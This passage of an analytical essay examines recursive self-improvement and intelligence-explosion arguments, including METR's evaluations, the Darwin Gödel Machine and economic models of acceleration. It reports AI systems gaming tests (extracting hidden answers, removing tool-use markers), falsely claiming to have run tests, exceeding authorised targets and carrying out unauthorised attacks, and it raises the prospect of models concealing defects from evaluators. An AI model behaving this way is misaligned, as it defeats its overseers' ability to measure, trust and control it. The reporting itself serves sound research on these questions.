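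These results are well above human level on particular measures, but they do not establish Chalmers's premise of equivalence, let alone extension. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Someone who thinks intelligence cannot be deliberately improved beyond the human level can still say that nobody has built a clear counterexample, though this defence gets weaker each time a model overtakes people on another kind of task.

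The best reply to the argument from language models is that partial understanding guided their design. The inventors of backpropagation used calculus, and the inventors of the transformer had reasons to think that attention would help. So the models do not show that people can improve intelligence in complete ignorance. Their developers resemble Watt, who also understood his machine only partly. This reply supports a weaker version of the objection, in which designers need some understanding of how a system learns, and it leaves no obvious role for the complexity of the human mind.

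### The cost of improving by score

Developers who cannot explain a model have to judge it by its results, so they depend heavily on proxy measures. Reinforcement learning makes this dependence more dangerous, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. If a model finds the expected answers to a program's tests and copies them into the program, that program scores as well as one that solves the problem.

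In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The estimate of Sol's ability depended mainly on how METR treated these attempts.

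| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. The last is probably far too high. METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. But it relied partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

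A model that writes and runs code can interfere with its own test, whereas a Cornish engine could not tamper with the locked counter that recorded its strokes. As the model becomes more capable, it may find more ways to interfere.

Developers can measure bad behaviour and train against it, but their measure is also a proxy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but Astra's perfect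 score on the first was a poor predictor of its behaviour on the second.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the model was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. But it sometimes carried on without permission, tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

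Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said work on safety always involves a trade-off. The stimulant drugs in the knapsack experiment also increased persistence but worsened another quality. OpenAI's decision shows how hard it is to improve one quality without damaging another, and that developers may need to understand a system better to control it than to make it more capable. It does not show that people cannot make models more capable without understanding them.

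OpenAI noticed the damage because it had tests that revealed it, as cattle breeders eventually had for fertility. But models, unlike cows, might learn to conceal their defects. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less. Those models might be safer, or training might have taught them to avoid detection, and METR says the usual tests before release cannot determine which.

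## Programs that improve programs

In every case so far, people or natural selection made the improvements. In an intelligence explosion, the improved system has to make the next improvement. The closest existing examples are programs that improve programs, including themselves.

### Early programs that stalled

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Suppose an engineer adds a feature that makes translated programs run 30 per cent faster. She translates the new compiler with the old one, which gives her a compiler that runs no faster but produces faster programs. When she uses it to translate its own code, she gets a compiler that also runs 30 per cent faster.

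If the engineer uses the faster compiler to recompile its own source code, she gets exactly the same file, because the compiler's code determines its output and greater speed only produces that output sooner. The improvement came from her idea, and recompiling doesn't add another. Developers use this repeated compilation as a test, because a difference between the second and third versions is a sign of a bug.

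Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could change how it looked for improvements. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of a useful concept. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the program's other concepts, so heuristics could alter heuristics. In 1981 he entered a fleet designed with EURISKO in a national tournament of a space-battle game and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent.

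The program also produced an early example of cheating. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic discovered something valuable.

EURISKO eventually stopped finding much that was new. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who debated in late 2008 whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly, explained this differently. Yudkowsky said its improvements had not led to enough further improvements, which was unsurprising in a program with nothing like a human programmer's ability to change code. Hanson emphasised the lesson Lenat had drawn, that the program knew too little about the world. Lenat spent the following decades on Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense facts entered largely by hand.

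Language models have since gained a great deal of knowledge from text and can write code, so programs built on them are a better test of self-improvement than EURISKO was.

### Waiting for a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. In the design described in *Gödel Machines*, the programmer gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, its entire code and its goal. The machine then searches for a proof that some change to its code would serve the goal better than continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

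This design requires more understanding than any other in the debate, because the machine needs a complete and correct description of itself. Two theorems limit what it could do.

Löb's theorem makes it hard for the machine to prove that a successor is safe. Suppose machine A accepts only what it can prove in a formal system T, and must decide whether to hand over to machine B, which will take any action that T proves to be safe. A cannot foresee all of B's actions, so it needs a general argument: B will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so B's actions will be safe. To make this argument in T, A would have to prove that whatever T proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. If T could prove this for every statement, it could also prove that 0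 equals 1. A could give B a weaker system that T can prove reliable, but B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one.

A can still check a particular change despite the theorem. If B differs from A only in using a faster method to sort lists, A can prove that both methods always give the same result without proving anything general about T. The theorem also doesn't affect a machine that accepts strong evidence instead of proof. Mathematicians, for example, train students even though they cannot prove that their own reasoning is always sound.

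Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general procedure can tell for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. So no procedure can sort all possible rewrites into those that help and those that don't. But a machine can reject every rewrite it can't judge and still find good ones among the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether a program solves a hundred given problems within an hour. The machine can answer that by running the program.

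A more practical difficulty is that most useful changes cannot be proved useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help a program built on one language model and hinder one built on another, depending on how the model was trained. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber writes that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That is true of provable rewrites, but people might still discover that a change helps by trying it.

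### Keeping what tests well

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
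2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

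The new features were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. The archive mattered because two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

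Picking the best of many agents by a noisy test exaggerates the gain, because the winner's score is partly luck. The score rose by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used for selection, but by only 16.5 on the full test. The rest of the gain carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

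In a comparison run, the first agent made all the changes, so the agents it modified got better at the test but the agent modifying them never improved. The gains in this run soon tapered off. This is the experiment's best evidence that improvements helped produce further improvements, though it comes from one narrow kind of task.

The language model's parameters never changed, so the system improved only the software around the model, similar to the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The rules for choosing parents and keeping agents also stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. This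 criterion is closer to what an intelligence explosion needs, because an agent with a high score may have disappointing descendants.

Zhang and colleagues also saw an agent cheat. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests when it had not, and the researchers used their system to look for a fix. They inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked the model's own text for the same markers. Finding them there would mean that the model was imitating tool use. One agent earned a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

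### AlphaEvolve and its own training

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not improve its language model, but AlphaEvolve, a program from Google DeepMind, has indirectly improved its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model makes the changes. The user supplies the test that scores the results, so the method works only on problems where a computer can score an answer.

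Training a large network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In May 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide these multiplications into smaller pieces. By the company's own figures, this made a key part of the calculation 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 1 per cent.

The loop was complete, but the gain from one pass was tiny. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected values, 1 per cent more computing lowers the error of a network with 7 billion parameters by about 0.0006, from 2.17. A slightly better Gemini would have to find much larger savings for the process to accelerate. Such savings also have a limit. Reorganising a calculation that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

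### How hard is the next mind?

Whether such gains compound depends on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's assumption that the ability to design minds grows in proportion to intelligence. He finds it plausible because small differences in ability among people sometimes lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing of importance. But this comparison covers only the narrow range of human ability, and a pattern within that range may not hold far above it.

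*Why AI may not foom* describes each possible improvement with two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the amount of thinking needed to make it. Suppose every improvement multiplies performance by 1.1. If each also takes 1.1 times as much thinking as the last, the improvements come at a steady rate. If each takes 1.2 times as much thinking, every improvement takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before.

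The writer Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that the difficulty of designing a mind grows too fast as its intelligence increases. In his example, the difficulty is the square of the intelligence. A machine with intelligence 2, twice that of the whole team that built it, can solve a design problem of difficulty 2. The best mind it can build therefore has an intelligence of √2, or 1.41, about 70 per cent of the machine's own.

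The example is inconsistent, because by the same rule a team with intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, not the machine of intelligence 2. To let the team reach 2, we have to make every designer four times as effective, so that a designer with intelligence I can build a mind of intelligence √(4I). The sequence then runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never passes 4. Naam's squares therefore support McDermott's suggestion that improvement begins but soon runs out, rather than the view that it cannot begin.

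The example also leaves out that a designer can build on her predecessor's work, as DeepMind's engineers did, instead of starting from nothing. Suppose that developing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and that each mind works at a rate equal to its intelligence. Raising intelligence from 10 to 20 then takes 400 − 100 = 300 units of work. The mind works at an average rate of 15 during this rise, so it takes 20 units of time. The table shows how the result depends on how quickly the difficulty grows.

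| Total work needed for intelligence I | Time to rise from 10 to 20 | Time to rise from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| √I | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| I | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| I² | 20 | 200 |
| I³ | 450 | 45,000 |

If the total work grows as the square of intelligence, intelligence keeps rising without limit, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The doublings speed up only if the total work grows more slowly than intelligence. Nobody knows which row describes real minds. The question may not have an answer until somebody defines what it means for one mind to be twice as intelligent as another, which IQ scores do not do. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the problem to estimating the number of alien civilisations from a string of unknown probabilities.

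### Thorstad, Chollet and the replies

Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find suggests that one of the slower rows applies. He also argues that a process with many parts is limited by the speed of its slowest part, that physical limits will eventually stop growth in computing power, and that performance rises slowly even while computing power grows exponentially. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time computing power doubles.

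Whether the chess example shows steady or exponential improvement depends on the scale. A player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above can expect to score about a hundred times as much. If the rating advantage grows steadily, the ratio of expected scores therefore grows exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

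Thorstad's semiconductor figures also give his opponents some support. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, doubling about four times. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips could do the research themselves, progress would accelerate as long as five doublings of capacity produced more than one doubling of research effort. So falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion. The outcome also depends on how much research the improved systems can do, and chips in 1971–2014 could do almost none without people.

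François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the first ARC test, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that a mind's surroundings and culture limit what it can do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He added that science already improves itself, because each discovery helps with the next, but it advances at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in the number of scientists and their funding.

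In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky argued that the brain makes an enormous difference even in the same surroundings, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people does not become a scientist. He added that the history of science shows only what happens when more people with the same kind of brain work on a problem, not what happens when brains improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argued that the evolution of human ancestors is better evidence, because their brains grew larger and more capable without any clear sign that each step took much more selection than the last.

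His point about science is good, but a history in which brains did not improve cannot show that improving them would lead to an explosion either. The evidence from evolution is also hard to interpret, because nobody can measure how much selection each step took. Greater intelligence may have become more useful as our ancestors acquired language and tools, which would have hidden a rise in the difficulty of improving it.

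### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into a question about percentages. They define the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They may leave the remaining discoveries easier or harder to make, and they produce more capable AI systems, which can help with the search. If computing power and human staff stay the same, progress speeds up by itself only if

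a + bc > 1.

Here *a* is the direct percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, *c* is the percentage by which the same gain raises the ability of AI systems, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent gain in ability raises the rate of discovery.

If a is 0.4 and c is 0.5, for example, b must be above 1.2 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Growth is exponential if the total is exactly 1 and slows down if it is lower. The four rows of the earlier table correspond to totals of 1.5, 1, 0 and −1.

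This condition does not refer to understanding. The complexity of the mind matters only if it makes one of these percentages small, and researchers can try to measure them without knowing how intelligence works. The condition also contradicts Good's claim that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, because the problems it faced could grow harder faster than its successors improved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", like the one that determines whether an epidemic spreads, and adds that the threshold does not lie at any particular level of intelligence.

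An acceleration could also fade. Suppose that training consists of two calculations that use equal amounts of computing, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing it needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that fades a "growth spurt". They also consider the possibility that AI systems become much better at designing algorithms but not at most other work, because it is easy to check whether an algorithm is faster. That kind of acceleration would not satisfy Chalmers's premises, which concern intelligence in general.

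To estimate how close the world is to the threshold, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents were launched, and the figure has been increasing. The 9 per cent is based on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which may overstate the gain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

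### AI systems at work on AI research

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI research its models do, all of them self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, which grades each piece of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None had reached AL5. Anthropic's own models graded the work using internal records such as Slack messages.

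A larger share of the work doesn't mean an equal increase in speed. If Claude had finished everything it led instantly, and the remaining 74 per cent had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so the real effect could be greater. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research in August significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the speed.

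Even this modest claim is hard to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report on weaker models, warns that people struggle to say accurately in surveys how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be as bad at judging their own speed. The review also points out that research could accelerate substantially before AI systems do all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

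One of Anthropic's findings supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become the slowest step. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It revives the phrase "complexity brake" and argues that adding agents and computing power to a problem produces more and more repetition. But review will stop being the bottleneck if AI systems learn to do it reliably. Another step will then become the slowest, and nobody knows how many such steps will remain.

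Independent researchers have tested whether AI agents can carry out a whole research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and computing power for experiments. The answers were not on the web for the agent to look up. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

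The agent did all of the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them after tests on data sets that were too small. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of its money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as human reviewers, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they got similar results.

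Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might do better. But the system failed mostly at judgement, such as deciding which experiment would settle a question or when to start again, and the tests that agents do well on rarely require such judgement.

Agents have done much better at research when the results can be clearly scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, asked agents to find ways of training a language model to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, that public tests can already measure. The agents' best methods reduced all ten significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used and to models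 up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers tried the same problems, their methods did worse. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could test many methods and keep the best. The result is still relevant to repeated improvement, because an intelligence explosion would need a way to stop each new system from losing something important. Here, AI systems repaired faults in another AI system without a full explanation of their causes.

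They could do so because somebody had already defined the faults and found a way to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the work of making AI systems safe is different. Some of it calls for judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether an argument for a new system's safety is sound. Agents might then produce a convincing argument with an error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Researchers who knew about the error could stop, but without that knowledge they would go on to build the next system, confident that it was safe.
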